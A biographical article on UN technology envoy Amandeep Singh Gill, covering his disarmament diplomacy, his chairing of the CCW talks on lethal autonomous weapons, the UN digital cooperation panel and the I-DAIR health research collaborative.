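# Amandeep Singh Gill: from disarmament diplomat to UN technology envoy

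## An Indian diplomat in disarmament, 1992–2018

Amandeep Singh Gill is an Indian diplomat and United Nations official who works on how states govern digital technology, including artificial intelligence (AI). He became known in June 2022, when UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed him Envoy on Technology. Since January 2025 he has headed the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which replaced the envoy's office. Before joining the UN, he spent about twenty-six years in the Indian Foreign Service, and for much of that time his subject was nuclear weapons.

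Gill started out as an engineer. The World Economic Forum's speaker profile, *Amandeep Singh Gill*, lists a degree in electronics and electrical communications from Panjab University in Chandigarh, where he was born. He then worked in telecommunications, according to *Nuclear Learning Revisited* (2009), a seminar notice from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation. The Permanent Mission of India's official biography, *Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill*, gives the fullest list of his postings. He joined the foreign service in 1992 and served abroad in Geneva (twice before becoming ambassador), Tehran and Colombo. In New Delhi he served once in the foreign ministry's United Nations division and three times in its disarmament division.

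The first of those three spells, from 1998 to 2001, began the year India tested nuclear weapons and covered the period when it was explaining the tests to other governments. The second, from 2006 to 2008, covered the talks that ended with the world's nuclear suppliers agreeing to trade with India, although it has never signed the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Gill returned to head the division from 2013 to 2016. The published biographies give his titles and dates but very little detail about what he personally did.

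In October 2016, as the Stimson Center's *Nuclear Learning* (2016) records, India named him ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. He took up the post that November. (The World Economic Forum dates it from 2017, but the mission's own page is the better authority.)

### The Conference on Disarmament

The Conference on Disarmament (CD) is the standing forum in Geneva where states negotiate disarmament treaties. Its 65 members include every state with nuclear weapons. It decides everything, including procedure, by consensus, which in practice means that no member objects. One delegation can therefore block a treaty, or the working group or timetable that might have led to one.

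Gill saw this early, as a junior member of India's delegation during the negotiation of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. A test ban had been on the arms control agenda since 1954, and multilateral talks opened in the CD in 1994, according to Johnson's *The 1996 Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (2004). By the summer of 1996, nearly every delegation could accept the text, but India objected that the five recognised nuclear powers had offered no timetable for disarming, and that the treaty would enter into force only after 44 named states, including India, had ratified it. India's refusal kept the text from leaving the Conference. Australia then took the same text to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, and the Assembly adopted it by 158 votes to 3. The treaty was the last that the CD produced. It has still not entered into force, hence the title of Johnson's later history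 of the negotiations, *Unfinished Business* (2009).

The CD has negotiated nothing since. Each year its members must agree on a programme of work before any negotiation can start, and the programme lapses at the end of the year. Western states have mostly wanted a treaty to end the production of fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium used in bombs. Many non-aligned states instead want talks on nuclear disarmament itself, and Russia and China want a treaty on weapons in space. Pakistan has long refused a fissile material treaty that would ban only future production, arguing that it would lock in India's larger stocks. In 2009 the members adopted a programme of work but failed to agree on how to carry it out before the year ended.

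The consensus rule alone does not explain the deadlock, since the CD completed the Chemical Weapons Convention under the same rule in 1992. But the rule turns any serious disagreement among the major powers, or between India and Pakistan, into a standstill. The problem also extends beyond the CD. Egeland (2017) points out in *The Road to Prohibition* that no state has ever dismantled a nuclear warhead as a direct result of multilateral negotiations.

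As India's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, Gill could block decisions, as any member could, and bargain over mandates. He knew the fissile material issue well, having served on a UN expert panel about it. The presidency rotates every few weeks in English alphabetical order, and India's turn did not come while he held the post. In February 2018 the members set up five subsidiary bodies to discuss the main topics but gave them no mandate to negotiate treaties, so an ambassador who wanted results had reason to look elsewhere in Geneva.

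In *The changing role of multilateral forums in regulating armed conflict in the digital age* (2020), Gill looks beyond consensus to more ordinary reasons why such bodies struggle. Forums meet about once a year, for a few weeks at most. Diplomats usually attend without engineers or officials from other ministries, although private companies now develop most of the technology. Arms controllers are also used to things they can count. A state that wants a bomb has to enrich uranium or separate plutonium, and inspectors can watch for both. Software has no comparable step to monitor. The same code can help police follow a terrorist plot or help an attacker do harm, so whether a digital tool counts as a weapon depends on its context. This argument is persuasive about digital technology but explains less about the CD, which is just as deadlocked over plutonium, a material that inspectors can monitor.

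### Conventional weapons and the laws of war

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a separate treaty with its own meetings. States adopted it in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. The convention contains general provisions, and the restrictions are in its protocols. The parties can add protocols over time, and each state chooses which ones to accept. The five so far cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. The laser protocol dates from 1995, before any army had put blinding lasers into general use, and supporters of early regulation often cite it.

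The CCW can grow in a way the CD cannot, and with about 125 parties in Gill's time it was also nearly twice as large. But its parties also work by consensus. When they could agree only on modest limits for landmines, a group of states negotiated a full ban outside it, the Ottawa treaty of 1997. Others did the same for cluster munitions in 2008. Those bans are stronger than anything the CCW produced, but several of the largest military powers, including India, have joined neither. Disarmament negotiators often face this choice between a weak rule that binds the major powers and a strong one that does not.

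When CCW parties want to study a new problem, they can set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) open to every party to the treaty. Many of the "experts" are diplomats, and the group can report only what all of them accept. Elsewhere in the UN, a GGE is usually a small panel of experts from selected countries. Gill had sat on panels of that kind on small arms, missiles and fissile material before he chaired the CCW's GGE on autonomous weapons in 2017 and 2018.

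The CCW is based on international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, which applies to all sides, whoever started the war. Its basic duty, distinction, requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military targets from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the military ones. Under the rule of proportionality, even an attack on a lawful target is illegal if the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Attackers must also take precautions, such as verifying the target and calling off the strike if the facts change. These duties require a judgement about a particular attack at a particular moment, which makes them hard to apply to a weapon that picks its own targets.

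States have been writing such rules in peacetime for only about 150 years. Gill dates the practice to the Geneva conferences of the 1860s and the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which renounced small explosive projectiles. The Hague peace conferences of 1899 and 1907 produced the Martens Clause, which protects people in war under the "principles of humanity" even where no treaty covers the case. Diplomats still invoke it when an unforeseen weapon appears.

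### Nuclear learning

While working as a diplomat, Gill wrote a doctoral thesis at King's College London on what he called nuclear learning in multilateral forums. He had been interested in the subject since at least 2008–2009, when he was a visiting scholar at Stanford and a 2009 seminar there had "nuclear learning" in its title. By November 2016 he had finished the thesis, and the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, invited him to talk about it.

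In 1987 the American political scientist Joseph Nye used the term "learning" to ask how the United States and the Soviet Union had come to share some beliefs about nuclear weapons, and whether those beliefs had made agreements possible. He distinguished simple learning, in which a government finds better means to the same end, from complex learning, in which it revises the end. Scholars have since argued about whether states can learn or only the people who work for them, and whether learning has to mean coming to believe something true. Gill moved the question from the two superpowers to multilateral meetings. This raises the issue of whether a delegation that leaves with the same instructions it arrived with has learned anything.

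His answer is easiest to follow in Gill's *Nuclear Security Summits* (2019), a history that uses the same idea. Sethi (2020), in *Learning Lessons From the Nuclear Security Summit Process*, lists the four signs of learning for which Gill checks each summit:

- a state abandons a position;
- it compromises on or adjusts a policy;
- participants develop new ideas and a shared understanding;
- governments put the compromises into practice.

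The first two can be seen in a negotiating record. The third is harder to identify, and the other three may have no practical effect without the fourth.

Nuclear security is a good example of how the knowledge of a few technicians became national regulation and then a treaty text. It means keeping nuclear and radioactive material, and the places that hold it, safe from theft and sabotage. It differs from non-proliferation, which is about stopping states from acquiring bombs. Hardly anyone treated nuclear security as a subject of its own in the first twenty-five years after Hiroshima. In 1972 a group of experts at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna drew up semi-formal recommendations for guarding nuclear material. The same year, terrorists attacked the Munich Olympics. A popular book by John McPhee about improvised bombs then brought the worry to a wider public. In 1974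 the US Congress created a new regulator whose duties included protecting nuclear sites from theft and sabotage, and the United States suggested an international convention, which states negotiated at the IAEA between 1977 and 1979.

Two more rounds followed. The collapse of the Soviet Union raised fears about unguarded nuclear material and unpaid scientists, and the United States helped pay to secure Russian sites. That cooperation led to a wider summit in Moscow in 1996. After the attacks of September 2001 and the exposure of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's smuggling network, governments turned their attention to terrorists and traffickers. The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, and in 2005 states agreed a convention against nuclear terrorism and amended the older convention on physical protection. Gill's chapter *A History of the Idea of Nuclear Security* (2020) stresses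 how much of this began in the United States or came from American work with Russia.

That history can be read as evidence against Gill's view. Each step followed a shock or an American initiative, so perhaps the learning came from events and the forums merely recorded the results. The four Nuclear Security Summits of 2010 to 2016 are a better test, because the kind of forum changed while the subject stayed much the same. US President Barack Obama started them to secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. Gill was India's "sherpa", the official who prepares a leader's part in a summit, so he writes as a participant.

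In the book's *Conclusion* (2020), he contrasts the summits with the work of the IAEA, whose member states had been passing a resolution on the subject since 1977. Experts could have continued that way, making slow progress and agreeing only on what every state would accept. The summits brought presidents and prime ministers together every two years, and nobody wanted to arrive empty-handed. Countries brought "house gifts", actions they had taken themselves, such as removing dangerous material from a disused site. Groups of countries brought "gift baskets", joint commitments that others were free not to join. At the third summit, in The Hague, the leaders had to work through a simulated loss of a radioactive device. The agenda also grew. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, the Seoul summit took up the link between safety and security, and later meetings added radioactive sources and the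 cybersecurity of nuclear plants.

This design is almost the opposite of the CD's. A gift basket needs no consensus, because a state that dislikes it does not join. That seems to be the most useful idea in the book for anyone designing a forum, though the states whose behaviour matters most may not join.

Sethi, an Indian nuclear policy scholar who admires the book, attributes much of the summits' success to circumstances rather than design. Washington and Moscow both feared nuclear terrorism at the time, and the Americans kept disarmament and non-proliferation off the agenda. When relations soured, Russia stayed away from the last summit in 2016. A harsher review in Defence Journal (2022), a Pakistani magazine, calls the analysis unbalanced and faults Gill for leaving out American nuclear supplies to strategic partners. The reviewer names no partner, but Pakistani readers would think first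 of India. The omission matters more for judging whether the summits' narrow agenda was fair than for explaining how they worked. Gill's explanation of their success depends on that narrow agenda.

### India's AI task force

Gill began moving towards AI while he was still at the CD. On 24 August 2017 India's Ministry of Commerce and Industry set up a task force on AI and the economy, chaired by V. Kamakoti, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. According to Kamakoti's slides, its job was to identify applications, encourage research and training, suggest ways to reduce harm, and propose elements of regulation. The World Economic Forum and Initiatives of Change's *Amandeep Singh Gill* both say that Gill "helped set up" the group. TaxTMI's copy of the membership list has him as member 15, among officials, academics and company founders. There is no record of which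 parts of the report he shaped, if any.

The report came out in March 2018 and urged India to see AI as a "scalable problem solver" as well as a source of growth. According to Digital Watch's *India*, it recommended creating a national AI mission to coordinate the ministries, setting up data banks and marketplaces through which industries could share data, and having India take part in writing technical standards for AI systems. The mission was to run for five years, and Inc42's *Indian Government Gears Up To Make AI Work For India* put its funding at 1,200 crore rupees, about $184 million at the time.

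In *V Kamakoti committee on Artificial Intelligence only skims the surface* (2018), the Indian journalist Prosenjit Datta complained that the task force's work indicated what the government should be doing without going into much depth, and he named national security and ethics among the weak spots. Gill, a member of the task force, was chairing international talks on both subjects at the time.

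## Chairing the UN talks on autonomous weapons, 2017–2018

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) is the UN's name for weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, though states have never agreed on a definition. The subject reached Geneva as a human rights question in 2013, when Christof Heyns, an independent expert who reported to the UN on unlawful killings, asked who would answer for the deaths such weapons caused and whether they could comply with the law at all. Some influential delegations thought the subject was a matter for arms control and the law of war, and in 2014 they had it moved to the CCW. Gill notes in his 2020 article for the *International Review of the Red Cross* that these delegations included the main owners and users of armed drones.

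The change of forum narrowed the debate to international humanitarian law, which accepts that soldiers kill one another and regulates how they do it, whereas human rights law starts from the right to life. Costa Rica, Mexico and the Holy See were among the delegations that disliked the change, and Sierra Leone's ambassador argued in 2017 that the Human Rights Council should also keep working on the subject.

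In December 2016, after three years of informal meetings, the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts and made Gill its chair. The group's mandate, quoted in the United Nations' *Final report* (2017), covered "emerging technologies in the area of" lethal autonomous weapons systems. The phrase is clumsy, but it let governments that denied such weapons existed still discuss the technologies.

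### A late start

The group was due to meet for the first time in April 2017, but too many CCW members were behind on the payments that fund the convention's meetings. Brazil owed most of the money and had paid nothing since 2010, according to *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2017). Mary Wareham coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental groups that wants a ban. The CCW's president, the British ambassador Matthew Rowland, postponed the session until August and then cancelled it. Brazil paid later in the year, and the group met from 13 to 17 November, for one week instead of two.

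Eighty-six countries attended. Gill gave much of the week to panels of invited experts, one each on technology, military effects, and law and ethics, and a fourth on issues that cut across all three. Sean Legassick of the AI company DeepMind told delegates that no weapon should operate without human control. Two speakers thought inspectors could verify a ban with industry's help, much as they do for chemical weapons. Gill wanted a wider conversation about emerging technology, but the delegates kept returning to weapons. That month the UN published *Perspectives on lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2017), by Nakamitsu, Gill and colleagues. It has a similar mix of contributors, including a lawyer, a roboticist and a retired air force officer.

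Gill also circulated a three-page "food-for-thought" paper of broad questions about the technology and its military, legal and ethical implications. Bode and Huelss (2017) answered some of the military questions in *The Implications of Emerging Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Sixteen delegations discussed Gill's paper on the Wednesday. In *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?*, a daily report from the talks, Acheson (2017) welcomed the format because it let states respond to each other's proposals. Acheson also found that most states already thought a binding instrument was the best option.

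By Friday most delegations were complaining that Gill's draft report lacked ambition and urgency. He replied that he shared their disappointment from a national perspective, but that it could sharpen the next year's discussion, when they could turn to policy. The delegations adopted the report at about seven that evening. Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems concludes first meeting* lists its main conclusions: international humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons, and states remain responsible for any new weapon they deploy.

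That mattered because earlier the same year a separate UN expert group on cyber conflict had broken down, mainly over whether international law applied to its subject. A Chinese delegate raised a similar worry in the CCW. The reply was that the CCW deals with armed conflict, where IHL plainly applies whether or not states need further rules.

The campaign called 2017 a "lost year". In December Gill and three other CCW officeholders responded by bringing the next session forward to February. Three weeks later, after checking whether rooms and money were available, he moved it back to April.

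### Describing the weapons without defining them

Disagreement over how to define autonomous weapons could have ended the talks in 2018. The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) lists the definitions that delegations proposed. One covered any system that "can select and attack targets without human intervention", which could include missile defences that navies have used for decades. Another covered only machines that fight "without any participation of an operator", and it is not obvious that any army owned one. The choice of definition would therefore greatly change which weapons a ban covered.

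When 84 countries met from 9 to 13 April, Gill had them collect characteristics first and leave the definition for later. The United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018) sets out four ways of doing this:

- **Separative:** discard characteristics that have nothing to do with the CCW's purposes and keep those that clearly do.
- **Cumulative:** put every proposed characteristic on a master list, then test each one against technical, legal or political criteria.
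- **Accountability:** ask which functions and decisions people would hand over to the machine in a given setting, without trying to measure its level of autonomy.
- **Purpose and effect:** start from the consequences that states want or fear.

Gill later called the delegates' approach a "LEGO exercise" because they stacked up attributes without choosing among them. He explained that the technology was still developing and that an early definition might leave out some route to autonomous weapons. He also suspected that delegates remembered the CCW's failed negotiations on cluster munitions in 2011. Definitions in arms control can contain exemptions that suit particular countries.

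The exercise did produce one shared conclusion, that no technical threshold will separate acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones. Autonomy is a matter of degree, and a single weapon can have a lot of it in navigation and none in choosing targets. The group therefore turned to what people do. But nobody can draft a prohibition without saying what it prohibits, so governments in no hurry could use the missing definition as a reason to delay. Surber (2018) reports in *Summary report on the 2nd Session of the Group of Governmental Experts* that some did so in August, arguing that talks must continue until everyone understood the terms.

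### The sunrise slide

Many states wanted the group to adopt "meaningful human control" as its standard, while others preferred "judgment" or "supervision". Gill set out the competing terms in a grid of four verbs, six qualifiers and eight nouns, which could be combined into 192 phrases.

He then shifted the discussion from the choice of words to the points in a weapon's life at which humans and machines interact. His "sunrise slide" showed four such points. Some delegations wanted to add one before the first and another after the last, and by August there were six, numbered 0 to 5.

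The counter-rocket, artillery and mortar system (C-RAM), which the group discussed in April, shows how the slide works. It protects a site such as a military base. Radar picks up an incoming shell, a computer works out its path, and a rapid-firing gun destroys it in the air. The United States presented the system to the group, and *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020), a later US statement, lists the presentation among the country's contributions. The official summary describes the system in one paragraph as a mix of human decisions and automation. The stages below also draw on the general American rules in the United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018).

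- **0. Political direction.** A government decides how much autonomy it will allow. Since 2012 a US Defense Department directive has deliberately permitted weapons that make some targeting "decisions", as long as people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment".
- **1. Research and development.** Engineers decide what the system will treat as a target, in this case a small object on the path of a shell or rocket. They also give the operator a clear display and a way to switch the system off.
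- **2. Testing, evaluation and certification.** Testers try it in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who is trying to fool it. They need to know that it will not fire on a friendly aircraft. Lawyers check that forces can use it lawfully.
- **3. Deployment, training, command and control.** Commanders choose the site and the rules for firing. Operators learn the system's limits. The US paper cites cases in which Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft, and says better training can prevent such mistakes.
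- **4. Use and abort.** A mortar shell leaves only seconds to respond, so the machine does the tracking and aiming while the operator watches and can intervene.
- **5. Post-use assessment.** Investigators go through the records of what the system detected and fired at, and someone answers for any harm.

In this example, people exercise most of their judgement before the shell is fired. An operator who has seconds to approve a shot may just press a button by reflex. The US paper says that such an operator has control of the weapon but exercises little judgement.

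C-RAM is also an easy case, since it fires at objects from a fixed position. In August, Sweden presented a harder one, an artillery shell that releases two smaller munitions over an area where a commander expects tanks. Each munition scans a circle 200 metres across with heat and radar sensors, then attacks a target or destroys itself. No one can call it off after release, so a person has no role at point 4. The weapon had been in service for fifteen years and had passed legal reviews in two states. The presenter argued that its precision made it less destructive than an ordinary explosive shell.

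Some delegations held that spreading control over six stages does not dilute responsibility, because accountability applies at every stage. But accountability is hard to assign when a programmer, a tester and a commander have each contributed to one mistake. The slide was still an advance on arguing about which adjective should describe human control. It also suited governments that disliked using human control as a legal test. In the same paper, the United States called Gill's framing helpful and the focus on "human control" misplaced.

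### For and against a treaty

By the end of the April session, 26 states wanted a ban, according to Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2018). Austria, China, Colombia and Djibouti had joined them that week. The African states and the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of more than 100 countries, both called for a binding instrument. France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States explicitly rejected any move to negotiate one. France and Germany had instead proposed a political declaration, which would commit governments publicly but not legally, followed by a code of conduct.

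China, though on the list, supported a ban only on the use of fully autonomous weapons, not on their development or production. A state could comply with such a ban and still build a full arsenal to use if it later decided to break it. China's position was still a change from November, when it had opposed any action at that stage.

The legal disagreement was about what a commander can know in advance. Knut Dörmann, then chief legal officer of the International Committee of the Red Cross, argued in August that when a machine starts an attack by itself, the place, time and nature of the attack are uncertain, which makes it hard to be sure the attack will spare civilians or avoid excessive harm. Christopher Korpela, an American lieutenant colonel who ran a robotics centre at West Point, replied in effect that war is uncertain anyway and that machines can help soldiers decide faster and more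 accurately. He said that if autonomy saves civilians, using it is more ethical than refusing to.

Korpela's case depends on how well the machines perform. Mary Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot and a professor at Duke University, thought autonomous weapons would discriminate far better than people once engineers solved the problems of computer perception. Those problems were still substantial in 2018. Gautam Shroff of Tata Consultancy Services told the group that otherwise accurate deep-learning systems made glaring errors with high confidence.

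Many campaigners would object even to a machine that never made a mistake, because it has no compassion and cannot understand what it means to take a life. Surber, who attended for the ICT4Peace Foundation, was unconvinced, since soldiers killing each other in battle do not show much compassion either. That is a fair reply to the argument from compassion, but it does not answer the point Dominique Lambert, a Belgian philosopher of science, had made in April that nobody can hold a machine accountable or punish it.

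India was on neither of Wareham's lists of states for and against new law. It belonged to the Non-Aligned Movement, whose paper called for a treaty, but did not call for one in its own name. In December 2023 it was one of a handful of states that voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons. As chair, Gill was supposed to be neutral, and nothing in the record shows him steering the group towards his government's view. But India could accept a slow, consensus-based process that ended without a treaty.

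### The last night

The group met again from 27 to 31 August 2018 and had to recommend what should happen next. Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty guaranteeing "meaningful human control over critical functions", meaning mainly the selection and attack of targets. Germany suggested further talks aimed at an agreed "Outcome Document". Neither proposal won consensus. The delegates ran eight hours over schedule and finished at 1:10 am on Saturday, 1 September. They recommended another ten days of meetings in 2019 under their existing mandate.

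They also agreed on ten "possible guiding principles", which fall into five groups:

- **Existing law.** IHL applies fully to all weapons. States must determine whether international law prohibits a new weapon, and should consider how the technology could help them comply with the law.
- **Human responsibility.** People remain responsible for decisions to use a weapon, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. Weapons must operate within a responsible chain of command, and policymakers should not treat the technology as if it were human.
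- **Risk.** Developers should guard against hacking, proliferation and acquisition by terrorists, and should assess and reduce risks from design to deployment.
- **Civilian technology.** Policy should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous systems.
- **Forum.** The CCW is an appropriate place to deal with the issue.

Most governments could accept all ten principles without changing any weapons programme. The strongest keeps accountability with people, which rules out blaming the machine as a defence. The principle about using technology to comply with the law reflects the American view that autonomy can protect civilians. Gill's 2020 summary of the "ten principles" lists only nine, omitting this one.

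The group listed four policy options: a binding treaty, a political declaration, practical steps to apply existing law better (such as sharing methods for legal reviews of weapons), and no further legal measures. These were not necessarily mutually exclusive, according to the United Nations report. Gill set out the arguments in a summary issued on his own responsibility. He regarded such summaries as a practical way to record disagreement without letting it block everything else. He also wrote about the talks in the magazine *UN Chronicle*.

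### Principles first

Campaigners thought the process was too slow and had no clear goal. Surber complained that there were few technologists and that delegates did not distinguish between weapons on land, under water and in the air, although autonomy is a very different problem in each. To her, supporters and opponents of a ban seemed to be delivering monologues.

Gill concedes much of this in the 2020 article, agreeing that principles may not be enough without a link to practice and accountability. He defends them because they let states build agreement over time on a complicated, fast-moving subject without first deciding what form a final accord should take.

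Gill puts much of the blame on how such forums work. They meet rarely, few engineers attend, and technology tends to appear on their fixed agendas under some broad heading. They are used to producing treaties, while standards and codes of conduct govern most digital technology. In all his work at the Conference on Disarmament and the UN Disarmament Commission from 2010 to 2017, Gill did not come across a single interaction with industry. He tried to improve on this with his panels and side events, although companies still had no direct part in making rules.

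Gill's remedy is to divide the work into three tiers. Companies would set technical standards, governments would regulate through national law, and international forums would agree on the norms above both. He compares the tiers to sliding doors because the share each covers can change. For autonomous weapons, the agreed principles would form the core. States would add shared understandings on how to review new weapons and rule out any that could not comply with the law, and on how people work with military AI, including software that only advises commanders. Engineers and companies would join a regular discussion of technology at the CCW. Each government would implement all this itself, and peer pressure would keep standards up.

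The plan can start while the treaty question is still open, and it covers advisory software that a ban on LAWS might miss. Its weakness is its reliance on peer pressure, which only works if governments can see what others are doing. Gill's group had noted in 2018 that few weapons reviews were public, and had heard concerns that verifying them could interfere in a state's national affairs. A government could describe its review process in Geneva and still field a dubious weapon.

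### The talks after Gill

The CCW's members gave the group seven days in 2019, not the ten it had asked for. Ljupčo Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia took over as chair. The 2019 session added an eleventh principle, that the interaction between humans and machines should ensure that any use of these weapons complies with international law. How much interaction is needed depends on the setting and the weapon. The principle came directly out of the work on the sunrise slide, and the CCW's members adopted all eleven that November. *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, by Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, called the talks the focal point of intergovernmental discussion on military AI.

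Gill had hoped that the 2021 review conference would adopt his scheme, but it agreed on little more than further meetings. In 2023 the members asked the group to formulate elements of a possible instrument by 2026. Secretary-General Guterres wanted negotiations under way by the same year. Travers (2026), in *Regulating 'Killer Robots'*, wrote that states would consider what might form the basis of an instrument at the November 2026 review conference.

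Seven countries went into that conference with a proposal to open negotiations, including Brazil, whose unpaid dues had led to the cancellation of Gill's first session. Russia blocked formal negotiations, according to Stanciuc's *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (2026), and activists accused the United States as well of obstructing stronger language. Early on Saturday, 21 November, after talks again ran late, the conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to make it binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling this a "significant achievement" while conceding that others might see the glass as half empty.

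Gill's principles-first approach has a mixed record. In 2018 the group could not even agree to aim for an outcome document, but it now has a deadline for working out an accord. That progress took eight years, however, and any one of the CCW's 128 parties can still block the result.

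## The digital cooperation panel and I-DAIR, 2018–2022

As India's ambassador, Gill took instructions from New Delhi, and as chair of the weapons talks he could recommend only what every delegation accepted. He then helped run the secretariat of a UN panel whose members spoke for themselves, and later started a health research project that depended on grants. In these two jobs he could propose more or less what he liked, but no government had agreed to his proposals.

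### The High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation

Guterres created the panel on 12 July 2018, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD, 2019). Its task was to suggest how governments, companies, researchers and civil society could work together on digital technology. Melinda Gates, the American philanthropist, and Jack Ma, co-founder of the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, chaired it. In a podcast interview, the Carnegie Council's *Technology Governance and the Role of Multilateralism, with Amandeep Singh Gill* (2023), Gill said it was the first time two people from outside government had chaired such a panel. He counted 22 members, 11 men and 11 women. UN documents list 20, probably because they leave out the two heads of the secretariat.

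The panel met in person that September, a few weeks after Gill's part in the weapons talks ended, and again in January. It delivered its report in June 2019. Gill was executive director and co-lead of the secretariat until August, according to the Geneva Graduate Institute's *UN Secretary-General Appoints Professor Amandeep Singh Gill as his Envoy on Technology* (2022). The report appeared in the panel's name, so it is hard to tell which ideas were his.

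On AI, the panel wanted designers to build autonomous systems whose decisions people can explain and answer for. Audits and certification schemes would check those systems against engineering and ethical standards, which governments would develop with companies and others. The panel also said that nobody should delegate life-and-death decisions to machines. This went further than anything Gill's group of governments had agreed nine months earlier. The group's guiding principles kept people accountable for using a weapon but did not rule out weapons that select which people to kill. The panel could be blunter because its members had no military interests to protect and governments did not have to follow its advice.

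The panel also thought that international work on digital policy was too scattered. In *The Age of Digital Interdependence* (2019) it offered three ways to organise it:

- **Internet Governance Forum Plus:** keep the UN's annual forum on the internet, which debates but decides nothing, and add small bodies to turn its discussions into policy proposals and to help governments that ask for advice.
- **Distributed co-governance:** let networks of volunteers from government, industry and civil society draft norms, much as engineers already write the internet's technical standards. Governments would then decide whether to turn the norms into law.
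- **Digital commons:** treat parts of the digital world as a shared resource, like the oceans or outer space. Different organisations would lead on different issues and compare results at a yearly meeting.

Distributed co-governance resembles the three-tier scheme that Gill proposed for military technology in 2020.

Wendell Wallach, an ethicist who interviewed Gill for the podcast, doubted that multilateral bodies were the right place for any of this. He argued that some companies are more powerful than all but a few states, and that few governments understand the technology. Gill replied that diplomats in theory represent the companies on their soil, but that foreign ministries often lack the resources or the inclination to consult even other ministries, so the UN has to reach companies and civil society directly. He accepted that seeking consensus makes the UN slow, but thought the delay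 worthwhile because it allows the UN to include countries that small like-minded groups leave out. The need to reach companies directly is a good argument for having people like Gates and Ma on a UN panel, though their presence gives companies no particular reason to do what the panel recommends.

### The 2020 roadmap

The UN asked member states and more than 300 organisations for their views on the recommendations, and over 100 replied. Groups of experts then discussed how to carry out the recommendations. Guterres published his response in June 2020 as the United Nations' *Road map for digital cooperation* (2020). He welcomed the panel's position on life-and-death decisions, which matched his own call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

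Guterres saw three gaps in international work on AI: developing countries were largely absent from the main forums, more than 160 sets of AI principles existed with no common platform to connect them, and many governments lacked the expertise to oversee the technology. According to the United Nations' *Providing Global Steerage on Artificial Intelligence*, he proposed an advisory body on global AI cooperation, with members from inside and outside government, to work on representation and training. He also planned to appoint an envoy on technology, the post Gill later held.

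eTrade for all's *Digital Roadmap* ranked these promises by the strength of their wording. Guterres wrote "I will establish" about a coalition on digital inclusion, but only "I intend to establish" about the AI advisory body. The distinction proved a fair guide, since he did not set up the AI body until October 2023.

He was even more cautious about how to organise digital governance. He reported momentum behind Internet Governance Forum Plus, the smallest change of the three models, and said some states were considering a national or regional trial of distributed co-governance. Discussion of all three would continue.

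### I-DAIR and the idea of a "distributed CERN"

The International Digital Health and AI Research Collaborative (I-DAIR) began in September 2019, the month after Gill left the panel's secretariat. The Geneva Graduate Institute's *Project Description* presents it as a way to advance the panel's recommendations on digital health. Fondation Botnar, a Swiss philanthropic foundation, convened the project and paid for its early work. The Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA), a foundation that brings scientists and diplomats together, also supported it. The Graduate Institute hosted the project and appointed Gill a professor of practice, and he taught master's courses there on international learning and on technology and security.

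According to I-DAIR's *Annual Report 2021* (2021), the Wellcome Trust, a British medical research charity, also became a funder in May 2021. That December, the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation, which the panel's co-chair had co-founded, sent a letter of commitment.

Medical AI programs that read scans or predict outbreaks learn from large numbers of health records. The biggest collections of records, the computing power and the specialists are concentrated in a few countries, and I-DAIR wanted to solve the problem this creates for others. A small country may have too few patients to train a good model, and good reasons not to send their records abroad. If it buys a foreign product instead, the model may work less well on its patients because it was trained on patients elsewhere.

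Gill proposed a "distributed CERN" for health AI, named after the physics laboratory near Geneva where countries share equipment that none would build alone. I-DAIR wanted to use a federated system, in which the data stay where they are, rather than a central facility that scientists travel to, as they do at CERN. In the usual version, each hospital or institute trains a copy of a shared model on its own records and sends back only the changes to the model's numerical settings. A central computer combines these changes into an improved model, and the cycle repeats. The sites need compatible records, adequate computers and trained staff, so I-DAIR also took on data standards and education.

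By the end of 2021 I-DAIR had agreed on hubs in Geneva, Singapore, New Delhi, Santiago, Tunis, Nairobi and Johannesburg. Two or more hubs were supposed to define a problem together and work on it with local data. I-DAIR had also signed memoranda of understanding with 39 partners in 20 countries, though such memoranda usually create few obligations. It planned to have nine hubs by the end of 2022 but still had seven at that point.

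Gill ran I-DAIR as project director and chief executive. It had no board or legal identity of its own while he was there. I-DAIR called this period its "incubation" and chose seven research areas to explore, called PathFinders, which ranged from outbreak monitoring to rules for health data.

### Mapping digital health research

I-DAIR released the Global Research Map, the first PathFinder to produce a result, in November 2021. The map was meant to show who was doing research on digital health and AI, and where that research was leading to inventions. Gill described its method in I-DAIR's *Global Research Map of Digital Health* (2021) as twin-track, with software searching publications and patents from 2011 to 2020 while partners carried out a qualitative survey.

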